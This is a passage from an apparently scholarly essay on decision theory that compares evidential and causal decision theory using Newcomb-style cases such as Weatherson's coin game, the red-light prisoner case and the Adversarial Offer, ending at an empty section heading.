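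Chloe follows Gallow's causal theory, which recommends Up on both Heads and Tails. The demon therefore learns nothing from her picks and always guesses at random. She averages $34 on Tails and ($40 + $400) / 2 = $220 on Heads. Over the whole game she averages $127, about three times as much as Erica.

The demon doesn't have to be nearly perfect. Let r be the probability that it correctly predicts what the chooser does on Tails, and suppose it still guesses as though its predictions were certain. Then V(Up) is 34r + 40(1 − r) and V(Down) is 44r + 22(1 − r), so EDT recommends Down whenever r is above about 0.64. With a demon that is right 80% of the time, Chloe would average about $110 and Erica about $58.

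### Why causalists disagree about Tails

Chloe's choice depends on which causal theory she follows. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is better whatever the predictor did, and Weatherson calls a theory causal if it recommends such options. But after Tails Chloe has no such option, because Up is better by $12 if the demon predicted Up, and Down is better by $4 if it predicted Down.

The standard formula for U doesn't give a fixed answer. Let p be the chooser's probability that she will play Down, which is also her probability that the demon predicted Down. Then, in dollars:

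U(Up) = 34(1 − p) + 40p = 34 + 6p

U(Down) = 22(1 − p) + 44p = 22 + 22p

Up is better when p is below 0.75, and Down is better when p is above 0.75. This is the reverse of Death in Damascus, because an option here looks better the more confident the chooser is that she will take it. Melissa Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, calls this feature of CDT "decision dependence".

*More decision theory stuff* (Pruss 2025) gives a simpler example. A nearly perfect predictor puts $100 in whichever of two opaque boxes it expects the agent to choose. The agent has evidence that she is 75% likely to choose box A, perhaps because people like her usually choose it. She infers that the money is probably in A, so U is about $75 for A and $25 for B, and she takes A.

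Some causalists think this reasoning is sound, because the agent's inclinations may be a clue to what the predictor did. Gallow disagrees in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020). He imagines a traveller whose fairy godmother has left a cake in whichever city she expected the traveller to visit. The traveller has a 90% chance of finding the cake if she goes to Damascus, but only a 60% chance if she goes to Aleppo. Yet if she starts out more than 80% confident that she will go to Aleppo, orthodox CDT recommends Aleppo. Gallow points out that she could decide on Damascus, and CDT would recommend it as soon as she did. He finds it implausible that a choice should be forbidden until she intends to make it and then required.

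He thinks a causalist should consider what each choice would reveal, but only about how much good the choice itself would do. In his view, EDT goes wrong by also rewarding a choice for revealing good things that the agent had no part in. When there are two options, this amounts to taking the one that does better on Chloe's measure of wealth created, which compares each option with what the other would have brought. If cake is worth 10 to the traveller, Damascus scores 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8 and Aleppo scores 10 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 2. After Tails in Weatherson's game, the scores are:

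Up: $34 − $22 = $12

Down: $44 − $40 = $4

Gallow's theory therefore recommends Up, however likely Chloe thought she was to play it. An equivalent method is to add up each row of the table and choose the option with the larger total. The totals are $74 for Up and $66 for Down.

Weatherson sorts causal theories into four families by how they handle choices like this one. The last column gives the average payoff each family's followers would get in his game.

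| Causal theorists | How to choose when each option is better if predicted | Pick on Tails | Average over the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank Arntzenius, Johan Gustafsson | As EDT recommends | Down | $42 |
| Ralph Wedgwood, Dmitri Gallow, Abelard Podgorski, David Barnett | Take the row with the larger total | Up | $127 |
| Jack Spencer, Melissa Fusco | Either option is permissible | Up or Down | $127 or $42 |
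| James Joyce | It depends on how likely the agent initially thought each option was | Up or Down | $127 or $42 |

Gustafsson defends *ratificationism*, the view that a rational choice must still look best supposing one has made it. Both Up and Down pass this test after Tails, so choosing between them requires some other criterion. The test can also favour bad options. Schwarz describes a case of Skyrms's in which the only option that passes is to open neither of two boxes and collect one cent, even though opening a box guarantees at least a dollar.

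Weatherson concludes that one should compare EDT with a particular causal theory, not with CDT as a whole. Followers of Arntzenius's causal theory take two boxes in Newcomb's problem, but they do exactly as badly as Erica in the coin game. So if her $42 were evidence that EDT is mistaken, it would be equally good evidence against Arntzenius's theory.

Chloe's $127 does not vindicate Gallow's theory either. Its followers still do worse than evidentialists in Newcomb's problem, a point Weatherson credits to a referee.

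### Changing a payoff that neither player considers

Weatherson next replaces the $400 with a variable, x, which the chooser receives if the coin lands Heads, she plays Up and the demon guesses Tails. As long as x is above zero, everyone still plays Up after Heads. After Tails, the chooser can't receive x, and none of the four values the players compare depends on it, so Erica still plays Down and Chloe still plays Up.

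The demon always guesses correctly when Erica plays, so she never receives x and her average stays at $42. Chloe's average is now (40 + x + 40 + 28) / 4, or (108 + x) / 4, which exceeds $42 only if x exceeds $60.

| Value of x | Chloe on Heads | Chloe on Tails | Chloe's average | Erica's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $220 | $34 | $127 | $42 |
| $60 | $50 | $34 | $42 | $42 |
| $20 | $30 | $34 | $32 | $42 |

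When x is $400, Chloe can ask Erica why she isn't rich, and when x is $20, Erica can ask Chloe the same question. But the theories disagree only about Tails, and each theory's reason for its advice is the same in both cases. If the argument from riches were sound, changing a prize for Heads would change which theory gave the right advice on Tails.

Weatherson thinks this happens because EDT and Gallow's theory are both *consequentialist* in the sense the economist Peter Hammond popularised in 1988. Roughly, a consequentialist judges a choice by the outcomes it can still lead to, and ignores what would have happened if earlier events had gone differently. A consequentialist who has seen Tails therefore gives no weight to prizes for Heads. But a player's average winnings include those prizes. In Weatherson's view, average winnings show which theory it would have been best to adopt originally,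 not what to do now. He concludes that evidentialists can't coherently appeal to the argument from riches, and suspects that no other consequentialist can either.

Weatherson allows that people who reject consequentialism might still use the argument. Functional decision theorists and followers of the evidential version of Meacham's cohesive decision theory choose whole strategies. They play Up on Tails when x is $400 and Down when x is $20, so they end up at least as rich as Erica and Chloe in both versions. But in the first version they must accept an average of $34 after Tails, while Erica gets $44, because of a $400 prize that they already know they can't win. Weatherson says there are independent arguments against such theories, especially from cases where people know that a usually reliable predictor has made a mistake.

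Which theory an agent should adopt also depends on when she adopts it. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives the example of a demon that bases its prediction in Newcomb's problem on the agent's DNA at birth. By causal standards, she then gains nothing by committing herself to one box after she is born. Timing matters in the coin game too. If Chloe could bind herself before the demon made its prediction, she would choose Up on Tails when x was $400 and Down when it was $20. After the prediction, her theory recommends Up for either value.

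Erica doesn't care whether the prediction has already happened, but she changes her mind when the coin lands on Tails. Before the toss, when x is $400, V is $127 for the plan of always playing Up and $42 for the plan of playing Down on Tails, so she would pay up to $85 to commit herself to always playing Up. Once she has seen Tails, she prefers Down. This violates what Schwarz calls the most popular formulation of dynamic consistency, on which anyone who may choose a plan at the start may also continue it later.

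### Can an evidentialist narrow the argument?

An evidentialist could reply that Weatherson has included games that are irrelevant to the disagreement. The theories give different advice only after Tails, so one should compare what people earn after Tails. Whatever x is, Erica then gets $44 and Chloe averages $34. This version of the argument from riches does concern the choice at hand, and it favours EDT.

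But this narrower argument could never favour any theory other than EDT. If people have the same evidence and their probabilities match the actual frequencies, those who take an option will earn, on average, its evidential expected value, and EDT recommends the option with the highest such value. A comparison that always favours evidentialists might help to explain their view, but it gives a causalist no independent reason to accept it. For that, evidentialists would need a test of success that EDT could fail. Total winnings in a game are such a test, and Erica fails it when x is $400.

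Philosophers don't seem to have replied to Weatherson's article in print. Its PhilArchive record lists no works that cite it. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026), a long defence of CDT, cites Gallow's dialogue but not Weatherson's article.

Neal makes an argument that bears on Weatherson's demon. He thinks a predictor could be almost perfect only by simulating a person's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, which identifies the mind with what it does rather than what it is made of, the simulation would itself be conscious. Someone facing Newcomb's problem then couldn't tell whether she was the real participant or the simulation. If she were the simulation, taking one box would cause the predictor to leave the million, so Neal holds that CDT recommends taking one box in this case.

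If Neal is right about how such a demon must work, a chooser who saw Tails in the coin game might also be a simulation. Her pick would then help cause the prediction, which affects what the real chooser wins on Heads. A causalist who cared about the real chooser's winnings would have to consider x after all. Weatherson rules this out by specifying that the chooser doesn't influence the prediction. EDT recommends Down even when the demon is right only two thirds of the time, so he could also use a less accurate demon that wouldn't need to simulate anyone.

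### Who has the better opportunities?

Erica can also use the causalists' opportunity defence. When the coin lands Heads, she and Chloe both play Up, which is plainly right, but Chloe averages $220 and Erica gets $40. The only relevant difference is that the demon predicted differently what each would have done on Tails, and neither can now affect that prediction, so Chloe seems to have the better opportunities.

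The next table gives each strategy's average over the whole game, with x at $400, for each prediction the demon might have made.

| | Demon predicted Up on Tails | Demon predicted Down on Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always play Up | $127 | $40 |
| Play Up on Heads and Down on Tails | $121 | $42 |

The demon's predictions always put Chloe in the left column and Erica in the right. Erica would have averaged $121 in the left column, and Chloe would have averaged $40 in the right, slightly less than Erica did. Each does the best she can with the prediction she faces, and almost all of the $85 gap between their averages comes from the difference in predictions.

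The game therefore fails Wells's condition of equal circumstances. A causalist who excuses Casey's poverty in Newcomb's problem must excuse Erica's here for the same reason. The difference also looks much smaller by Chloe's measure of wealth created. Given the prediction she faces, Chloe earns $6 more on average than she would have with Erica's strategy, and Erica earns $2 more than she would have with Chloe's. Chloe is still ahead, but by $4 instead of $85.

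This doesn't hurt Weatherson, who isn't trying to refute EDT. He is arguing against evidentialists who reject the opportunity defence in Newcomb's problem and hold that foreseeably lower winnings are enough to condemn a theory. They can't then excuse Erica's lower winnings by saying that the demon offered her less.

She may instead say that Erica and Chloe faced different choices because they had different evidence. Ahmed makes this complaint about Newcomb Coin Toss, but Weatherson denies that she can repeat it here. He argues that everyone in the coin game would play Up on Heads and knows that the demon expects this. The choosers are therefore in the same subjective state when they see Tails, so their different picks can't come from different beliefs.

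That is a good answer for Tails. Erica and Chloe may have different beliefs there about what the demon predicted, but only because they expect to make different choices now, and such beliefs don't affect V. But Chloe gets richer than Erica on Heads, where their beliefs do affect V. Chloe knows she would have played Up on Tails, so she expects the demon to guess at random, and V(Up) is $220 for her. Erica knows she would have played Down, so V(Up) is only $40 for her. If Ahmed can object to comparing people who expect to act differently later, he can object for much the same reason to comparing people who know they would have acted differently if the coin had landed the other way.

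On Heads, the demon treats Chloe better than Erica because of what each would do on Tails. Erica would get the same treatment as Chloe if she were disposed to play Up, whichever theory she endorsed, so the demon differs from the mind reader who paid only evidentialists. The game is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard if the dilemma includes both results of the coin, since everyone with the same strategy then gets the same payoffs. If the dilemma is only the choice after Heads, the game is unfair, because two people who do the same thing can get very different amounts.

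Wells's two-stage problem is harder for an evidentialist to dismiss than Weatherson's game. In Wells's problem, Eva can say that she and Casey expected to make different choices later, but not that Casey was more likely to find a cheque in the box. Erica can give both excuses in Weatherson's game. A causalist who wants to use an argument from riches against EDT would therefore do better with Wells's problem. Weatherson's game is more useful to someone who wants to give up such arguments altogether.

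## The red-light case: paying to make bad news less informative

In Viewcomb and Newcomb Coin Toss, Eva gets something for her fee, because paying changes what she will choose later. Isaacs and Levinstein think it would be harder to excuse an evidentialist who pays and gets nothing. They describe such a case to support Lewis's charge that EDT recommends managing the news.

Isaacs and Levinstein don't think Newcomb's problem proves this, because FDT and Meacham's cohesive decision theory also recommend taking one box, and neither does so because one-boxing is good news. So they looked for a choice that EDT recommends and its rivals don't.

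On Ahmed's narrower view, a theory is ostrich-like only if it recommends manipulating one's beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, since taking it is no evidence that anything is fantastic. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill and don't want to argue over the word "ostrich-like".

### The prisoner and the light

John's captors toss a fair coin in private. If it lands heads, they will free him unharmed, and if it lands tails, they will torture him. First he spends two rounds in a cell with a light, which works as follows unless he interferes with it:

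| | Green light | Red light |
|---|---|---|
| Coin landed heads | 90% | 10% |
| Coin landed tails | 10% | 90% |

John has a choice only if he sees red, in which case he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light is red too. The captors then erase his memory, so he never knows which round he is in. He is certain that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red. He cares a little about money but much more about avoiding torture.

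John now sees a red light. Paying can't change how the coin landed, so CDT recommends keeping the dollar. FDT recommends the same, because John's decision procedure doesn't influence the coin either.

EDT recommends paying. If John doesn't pay, the red light means he has a 90% chance of torture. If he does pay, he also pays at any other red light, so his two lights must be either red and red or green and red. In the first case, he rigged the second light, so only the first is informative and the chance of torture is still 90%. In the second case, neither light was rigged and their evidence cancels out, so the chance is 50%. Since he doesn't know which case he is in, his probability of torture is between 50% and 90%. That is better news than 90%, and well worth a dollar to him.

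### Why the lights need to be bright and dim

This reasoning relies on a disputed view about *self-locating belief*, which is belief about one's own place in the world, such as "this is round 2". The standard puzzle is Adam Elga's Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember any earlier awakening. When she wakes, "halfers" think she should be 50% confident of heads, and "thirders" think she should be one-third confident. The dispute continues, and *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans, 2026) gives a new argument against one kind of halfer.

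Some philosophers accept the Relevance Limiting Thesis, on which self-locating evidence should never affect beliefs about anything else. On this view, John learns from seeing red now only that he sees red at least once. On average, 590 out of 1,000 prisoners see red at least once, and 495 of those 590 are tortured. Paying doesn't change these numbers, because a prisoner can pay only after he has seen red. John's probability of torture is therefore 83.9% whether or not he pays, so under EDT he keeps his dollar.

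Isaacs and Levinstein say that most philosophers reject the thesis and that it has a strange consequence. Suppose the captors replace each green flash with the sequence green, green, red, and each red flash with green, red, red. John is then sure to see both colours, so on this view he learns nothing about the coin from the flashes.

They also use a device from Michael Titelbaum to change the case so that the thesis no longer matters. A second fair coin determines whether the light is bright in round 1 and dim in round 2, or the reverse, so John never has the same experience twice. If he sees a dim red light, followers of the thesis can use the fact that he sees a dim red light at some point, and they get the same probabilities as everyone else. Halfers and thirders agree too, because their dispute is about cases in which the number of experiences varies, and John always has two.

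Suppose that 2,000 prisoners pay whenever they see red and 2,000 others never pay. The average results are:

| | Payers | Non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners who suffer torture | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Prisoners who see a dim red light | 1,090 | 1,000 |
| Prisoners who see a dim red light and suffer torture | 945 | 900 |
| Probability of torture, given a dim red light | 86.7% | 90% |

Of the 945 payers who see a dim red light, 450 see it in round 1. Another 500 payers, whose coin landed tails, see the dim light in round 2. It is red for 495 of them, made up of the 450 who saw red in round 1 and rigged the device, and 45 of the 50 who saw green. If John thinks torture is as bad as losing $1,000,000, reducing its probability from 90% to 86.7% is worth about $33,000 to him.

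All of this improvement comes from the possibility that he is in round 2. In round 1, a red light means a 90% chance of torture whether or not he pays. In round 2, it means a 90% chance if he doesn't pay and 83.9% if he does, because someone who pays may have rigged the light he is looking at. But no light is left to rig in round 2, so paying then has no effect and is only evidence that he would have paid earlier.

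### Choices in rooms of different colours

An evidentialist might hope to avoid this result by changing her view of self-locating belief. That does help with some bets. In an example from *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), an agent wakes once after heads and twice after tails. Choosing Left pays 5 if the coin landed heads, and choosing Right pays 2 at each awakening if it landed tails. Before the experiment, Left is worth 2.5 on average and Right is worth 2. But an evidentialist who is a thirder will choose Right when she wakes:

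V(Left) = 1/3 × 5 = 1.67

V(Right) = 2/3 × 2 × 2 = 2.67

She counts the second awakening twice, once by raising her probability of tails and again by assuming she makes the same choice both times. If she were a halfer, she would choose Left. Rachael Briggs argued in 2010 that evidentialists who are halfers, like causalists who are thirders, can avoid accepting sets of bets that guarantee a loss.

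However, *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) showed that this protection fails if the awakenings look different. Beauty wakes on Monday and Tuesday, and two fair coins determine the colours of her rooms. The first makes Monday's room white or black. The second makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's. Before the experiment, a bookmaker offers her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her another that costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey.

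| | Tuesday's room is grey | Tuesday's room is the opposite colour |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | +22 | −20 |
| Bets on waking | −24 | +9 on each day |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Suppose she wakes in a white room. Halfers and thirders agree that the other room is black with probability 2/3. A causalist values the second bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2, so she refuses it. An evidentialist assumes that she would accept in a black room too, so she values it at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +4. The evidentialist accepts every bet and is certain to lose 2.

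She could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about what she would do in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right, unless we have reason to think the side matters.

The same denial would let John keep his dollar, since paying at a dim light matters only as evidence that he also pays at bright ones. Isaacs and Levinstein say, without showing the calculation, that John would rather pay at every red light than only at dim ones or only at bright ones. This doesn't seem right. If he sees a dim red light and his plan is to pay only at bright ones, his probability of torture is also 86.7%, and he keeps his dollar. He would prefer that plan if he could have it, and he pays only because he is certain that he treats all red lights alike.

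Both cases also work without memory loss. Isaacs and Levinstein mention a version in which John has a twin and each twin is sure that they choose alike. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two women who share an account and can't communicate.

### Who does better

Payers suffer torture exactly as often as non-payers, and they lose an average of $1.09 each. The coin was fair and had landed before anyone saw a light, so non-payers had no better opportunities than payers, and the case meets Wells's condition of equal circumstances. Isaacs and Levinstein restate Ahmed and Price's argument with "not paying" in place of "one-boxing" and conclude that EDT is committed to the foreseeably worse option. They complain that Arntzenius's baseball bet shows only a long-run tendency, but here the loss is certain, because anyone who pays ends up $1 or $2 poorer than if he had always refused, however the coin landed.

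An evidentialist can give the same reply as in the baseball bet. EDT recommends paying only after John has seen red, so under the same-information condition we should compare people who have seen the same light. Among those who see a dim red light, the ones who pay are tortured less often.

Isaacs and Levinstein answer that this is only because payers create extra red lights. In the table, 90 more payers than non-payers see a dim red light, and the captors will free half of them. Adding these people to the group lowers its torture rate without helping anyone. Similarly, a hospital could lower the death rate in its cardiac ward by admitting healthy visitors.

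The evidentialist's reply is consistent, but her argument is much weaker here than in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers do better than two-boxers both overall and among people with the same evidence. In the red-light case, payers do better only within a group that their own payments have diluted.

Isaacs and Levinstein compare John's payment to subscribing to a service that warns people the day before they get a migraine. For an extra fee, the service also sends false warnings at random, which makes each warning less worrying. EDT doesn't recommend paying the fee, since the subscriber will have as many migraines either way. But someone who has received a warning would be glad to learn that she had paid it. John pays now to get the same kind of good news about his own past.

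### Would a different kind of evidentialist pay?

Isaacs and Levinstein reject Wells's comparison of Eva and Casey because the two expect to make different choices later. Their own case may seem open to the same objection, since a reflective evidentialist expects to pay at every red light and a reflective causalist expects never to pay. As a result, they have different beliefs about torture after seeing the same dim red light.

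But this difference doesn't change the value of paying under EDT. To work out V(pay), John supposes that he pays now, and this settles what he does at the other light too. V(pay) is therefore the same whatever he previously expected to do, unlike V(look) in Newcomb Coin Toss. So their complaint about Wells doesn't undermine their own case.

John's uncertainty in advance about what he does at the other light matters. If he were sure that he pays there whatever he does now, paying now would give him no further news, and he would keep his dollar even under EDT. Two older ways of amending or defending EDT rely on similar reasoning.

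According to Eells's tickle defence, an agent in Newcomb's problem can feel the pull, or "tickle", of the beliefs and desires that cause both the prediction and her choice. Once she has noticed it, EDT recommends taking both boxes. Isaacs and Levinstein say this defence can't help John, because his probability of torture depends on what he actually chooses, not on what he feels inclined to choose. They are right as long as John is certain that he chooses the same way at both lights, because refusing now would then show that he also refuses at the other light, however strongly he felt inclined to pay.

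They add that the case still works if John is less than certain that he will choose alike at both lights, but then the tickle defence is harder to dismiss. If he thinks he will probably choose alike because the same beliefs and desires move him each time, he may already learn what he does at the other light by noticing them. This assumes that he has no doubt about which decision rule he follows. Neal questions a similar assumption about Newcomb-like problems, since many people have made mistakes about decision theory for decades despite careful thought. If John is also unsure which rule he follows, he may still learn something from his choice that he didn't learn from noticing his beliefs and desires.

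The other proposal is to add the ratificationist's requirement that a choice still look best once one has decided on it. Suppose John has decided to pay. His decision is evidence that he pays at the other light, so handing over the dollar gains him nothing more. Paying is therefore not ratifiable, but refusing is. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that this requirement would probably change EDT's advice, but they doubt it because it sometimes rules out every option, as it does in Death in Damascus if the man must simply pick a city. Evidentialists would also lose the argument from riches, because one-boxing isn't ratifiable either. Someone who has decided to take one box expects the million to be there and would do better by taking both.

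### An evidentialist answer

Evidentialists don't seem to have replied to the red-light case in print. The nearest thing to a reply is a 2024 online essay, *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, which defends evidentialists who lose money in bets like Beauty's. It argues that if Beauty could commit herself before the experiment, EDT would recommend committing not to take both bets. If she wakes without having done so, the guaranteed loss from taking both bets doesn't show that accepting the second is a mistake. She should do what is best given what she now believes, taking into account what her choice indicates about her other awakenings.

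John could say much the same. Before the first light, his probability of torture is 50% whether or not he plans to pay, so he would commit himself to keeping his money. Once he has seen red, he no longer has that option. But the defence suits Beauty better than John, because if she is right that she also accepts the bet at her other awakening, that bet could win her money, while if he is right that he also pays at the other red light, he only loses another dollar.

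Another essay, *How to not do decision theory backwards*, argues that a verdict about a case needs reasons behind it, however obvious it seems. Isaacs and Levinstein say John obviously shouldn't pay, but they also give a reason, that paying does nothing about the torture. An evidentialist may answer that this assumes CDT, since she never claimed paying would prevent torture. She would then have to say why John should spend money on evidence that he has already interfered with his evidence.

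## The adversarial offer: two-stage problems in which causalists lose

Causalists, too, sometimes pay money and get nothing for it. The argument from riches had not settled the debate, so Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, looked for a case in which a causalist voluntarily loses money she could have kept. Newcomb's problem is not such a case, because nobody leaves it poorer than she arrived, and a causalist who expects the opaque box to be empty wouldn't pay more than $1,000 to play.

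In the Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each. Casey, the causalist, may buy either box or neither, but not both. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that he predicted she would not buy. They both believe that his prediction is right 75% of the time, and Casey has no coin or other random device that the seller can't predict.

| | Seller predicted box 1 | Seller predicted box 2 | Seller predicted no purchase |
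|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy box 2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A box that Casey buys holds $3 only if the seller was wrong, so:

V(buying either box) = 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

Declining is worth $0, and EDT recommends it.

CDT works with Casey's probabilities for the three predictions, without treating her choice as evidence about them. Call these p₁ for box 1, p₂ for box 2 and p₀ for no purchase. Box 1 holds money unless the seller predicted that she would buy it, and the same goes for box 2:

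P(money in box 1) = p₂ + p₀

P(money in box 2) = p₁ + p₀

The two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so they can't both be below one half. Whatever Casey believes, at least one box has at least a 50% chance of holding $3, and its causal expected value is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Simple CDT therefore always recommends buying a box. For example, if p₁ is 0.6, p₂ is 0.3 and p₀ is 0.1, then U is $0.20 for box 1 and $1.10 for box 2, so Casey buys box 2. Once she has paid, she agrees with the seller that her box is probably empty and that its expected value is only $0.75.

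The seller can still profit with less than 75% accuracy if he changes the $3 he puts in a box. If he is right with probability ½ + ε, he can use any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At 55% accuracy, the upper limit is about $2.22. If he uses $2.10, CDT still values one box at least 5 cents above its price, but the buyer loses 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the game to rock-paper-scissors, in which most people follow patterns that an opponent can exploit. One online program had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

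They think a voluntary loss is better evidence than low winnings, because any theory does worse than some rival if a mind reader simply pays the rival's followers. But the mind reader can't generally make people hand over money they could have kept. If he leaves boxes empty for causalists, a causalist who knows this won't buy one. Focusing on voluntary losses seems a sensible way to exclude payers who reward a theory by name, but evidentialists can take such losses too. An evidentialist loses 2 on Conitzer's earlier bets on the coloured rooms, although she could have refused them all, and the prisoner John gives up a dollar for no benefit.

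### Paying to avoid the boxes

Evidentialists and causalists disagree about how to calculate an expected loss, so Oesterheld and Conitzer also look for a guaranteed one. A *Dutch book* is a series of deals that a person accepts one by one and that together guarantee her a loss. To build one, they add a choice before Casey buys a box. If they instead let her undo the purchase afterwards for a small fee, she might not buy a box in the first place, because she could foresee undoing it.

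On Sunday the seller makes his prediction and fills the boxes. On Monday he tells Casey that for 20 cents he will cancel Tuesday's offer. He hasn't tried to predict whether she will accept, and she can't commit on Monday to what she will do on Tuesday.

| Monday | Tuesday | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 20 cents | No offer | −$0.20 for certain |
| Refuses to pay | Buys a box | −$0.25 on average |
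| Refuses to pay | Buys neither box | $0 for certain |

Casey would like the last row best, but she knows that she follows CDT and will buy a box on Tuesday. Even if she doesn't know which one, she expects it to have a 75% chance of being empty, because on Monday she treats Tuesday's purchase like any other future event that she can't control directly. She therefore pays 20 cents to avoid an expected loss of 25 cents, although the seller would have preferred her to refuse.

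An evidentialist who somehow expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so any fault lies in what CDT recommends on Tuesday. Wells had to interpret Eva's fee in Newcomb Coin Toss the same way.

Oesterheld and Conitzer think Casey's change of mind is harder to defend than some others. A causalist stops wanting to commit herself to one box once the predictor has examined her, because she can no longer influence whether the million is in the box. An evidentialist stops wanting to commit once she has seen inside two transparent boxes, because what she saw makes her choice useless as evidence. But Casey has had no influence over the boxes' contents since the seller filled them on Sunday, and she learns nothing about them between Monday and Tuesday.

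By this standard Eva has a better excuse than Casey, since the light does give her information. But a causalist may think that Oesterheld and Conitzer have overlooked the event of Casey making her choice on Tuesday, which she could only predict on Monday.

### Did the seller offer causalists less?

Casey can't explain these losses the way she explains her poverty in Newcomb's problem. At least one of the seller's boxes always holds $3, so she could have gained $2 by picking the right one. She could also have declined at no cost, whatever the seller had predicted.

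But buyers and evidentialists don't meet Wells's condition of equal circumstances. The seller usually expects Eva to decline, so he usually fills both boxes for her and only one for Casey. The next table compares all the options given how each player's boxes were actually filled, as Chloe did in Gallow's dialogue. We assume that when the seller is wrong about a buyer, he expected her to buy the other box, and that when he is wrong about someone who declines, he expected her to buy each box equally often.

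| What the player does | Average from box 1 | Average from box 2 | Average from declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys box 1 | −$0.25 | +$1.25 | $0 |
| Buys box 2 | +$1.25 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Declines | +$1.63 | +$1.63 | $0 |

Neither Eva nor Casey does as well as she could have with her boxes. Eva forgoes the most, and Casey may criticise her for declining two boxes that were probably full. But the opportunity defence works for two-boxers partly because they make the most of what they are offered, and Casey doesn't do that here. She can correctly say that the other box was the better buy, but this would have been true whichever box she bought, and she knew that beforehand.

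So Wells's condition lets a causalist dismiss the comparison with Eva, but it doesn't explain why Casey bought a box that she would expect to be a bad deal as soon as she had paid for it, a problem that doesn't depend on comparing her with anyone else.

### Coins and unstable choices

A causalist might deny that anyone could predict her well enough to run this scheme. Neal wonders whether one of his arguments would show that the Adversarial Offer can't occur, but leaves the question open. Such an argument would have to rule out predictors that do only slightly better than chance. Oesterheld and Conitzer also point out that if the buyer is a deterministic computer program, a seller with its source code can predict it perfectly. It would be strange to conclude that no such program could follow CDT.

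Suppose instead that Casey can toss a coin to choose her box. The seller can then be right only half the time, so she gains 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average. But simple CDT never strictly prefers the coin, because the causal value of tossing it is the average of the values of the two boxes, which can't exceed the value of the better one. With the figures above, tossing the coin is worth 65 cents and box 2 is worth $1.10. Casey would toss the coin only if she were indifferent between the boxes, and even then she might break the tie another way, such as by taking the first option in alphabetical order.

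The seller can also discourage coin tossing. In one version he watches Casey and empties both boxes if he sees her toss a coin. Tossing a coin would then cause her to lose her dollar, so CDT advises against it, and she faces the original problem again.

Ratificationists test whether a choice still looks best once the agent has decided on it. Buying either box fails this test. Declining fails as well, because if Casey has decided to decline, she expects both boxes to be full and would rather buy one. When an unpredictable coin is available, tossing it is the only choice that passes. But if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever he predicts a toss, tossing fails too, because once Casey had decided to toss, she would prefer to keep her dollar.

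In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz thinks the argument against CDT relies on an unattractive version of the theory, which evaluates the boxes by the probabilities Casey had before she began to deliberate. On the version he prefers, an option must maximise causal expected value at the time of choice. Casey then can't rationally choose either box, because once she settles on one, the other looks better. Nor can she rationally choose to decline. She should remain undecided, and something other than a rational choice will eventually determine what she does.

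The outcome depends on what the seller can foresee. If he can foresee that Casey will be undecided but not which way she will go, her choice is as unpredictable to him as a coin toss. She makes a profit on average, has no reason to pay on Monday, and does better than Eva. If he can foresee how her indecision will end, no choice or state of indecision is stable. Schwarz says that declining still seems better than buying, and that a causal theory which agreed would avoid the problem. He also finds it understandable to hold that rationality neither requires nor forbids any option here. On that view, Casey should pay the 20 cents if she expects to buy a box, but CDT would not have required her to buy it.

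This is a fair defence of paying on Monday, since someone who knows that she is about to do something foolish may have good reason to pay to prevent it. Tuesday's choice is harder for Schwarz to account for. If CDT gives no verdict, it doesn't help a person who could avoid a loss by walking away. If CDT favours declining, Schwarz has to explain why, and the natural explanation is the comparison EDT makes, that people who buy lose 25 cents on average while people who decline lose nothing.

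Oesterheld and Conitzer consider two further repairs. Under one, Casey follows the plan she would have committed herself to on Monday. Declining both offers leaves her better off in every circumstance than paying 20 cents, so she would no longer pay. But this doesn't help with the one-stage offer, where she has no earlier plan to follow. It also makes later decisions depend on trivial earlier ones. Suppose that on Thursday an agent decides whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday the predictor examines her, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's problem. If she must follow the plan she would have chosen at her first decision, she takes one box, whereas she would have taken both if nobody had offered her the peppermint.

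The other repair lets Casey hold several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the least favourable set. On one set the seller almost certainly expected her to buy box 1, and on another box 2. Each box then has a worst case close to −$1, so she declines both. She still takes two boxes in Newcomb's problem, since the worst case there is $1,000 for two boxes and nothing for one. Of all the replies, this one best keeps what causalists like about their theory, but they must give up the idea that a rational agent has a single probability for each event. Some philosophers also hold that when two bets are roughly opposites, as the two boxes are here, a rational person should always accept one of them. Casey breaks this rule by declining both.

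Oesterheld and Conitzer call the Adversarial Offer "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. That seems right about the simple theory that evaluates boxes by whatever probabilities Casey starts with. It is less clear that the offer also refutes two-boxing, since an agent who follows the last repair declines the seller's boxes and still takes both of the predictor's.

### A better pair of choices

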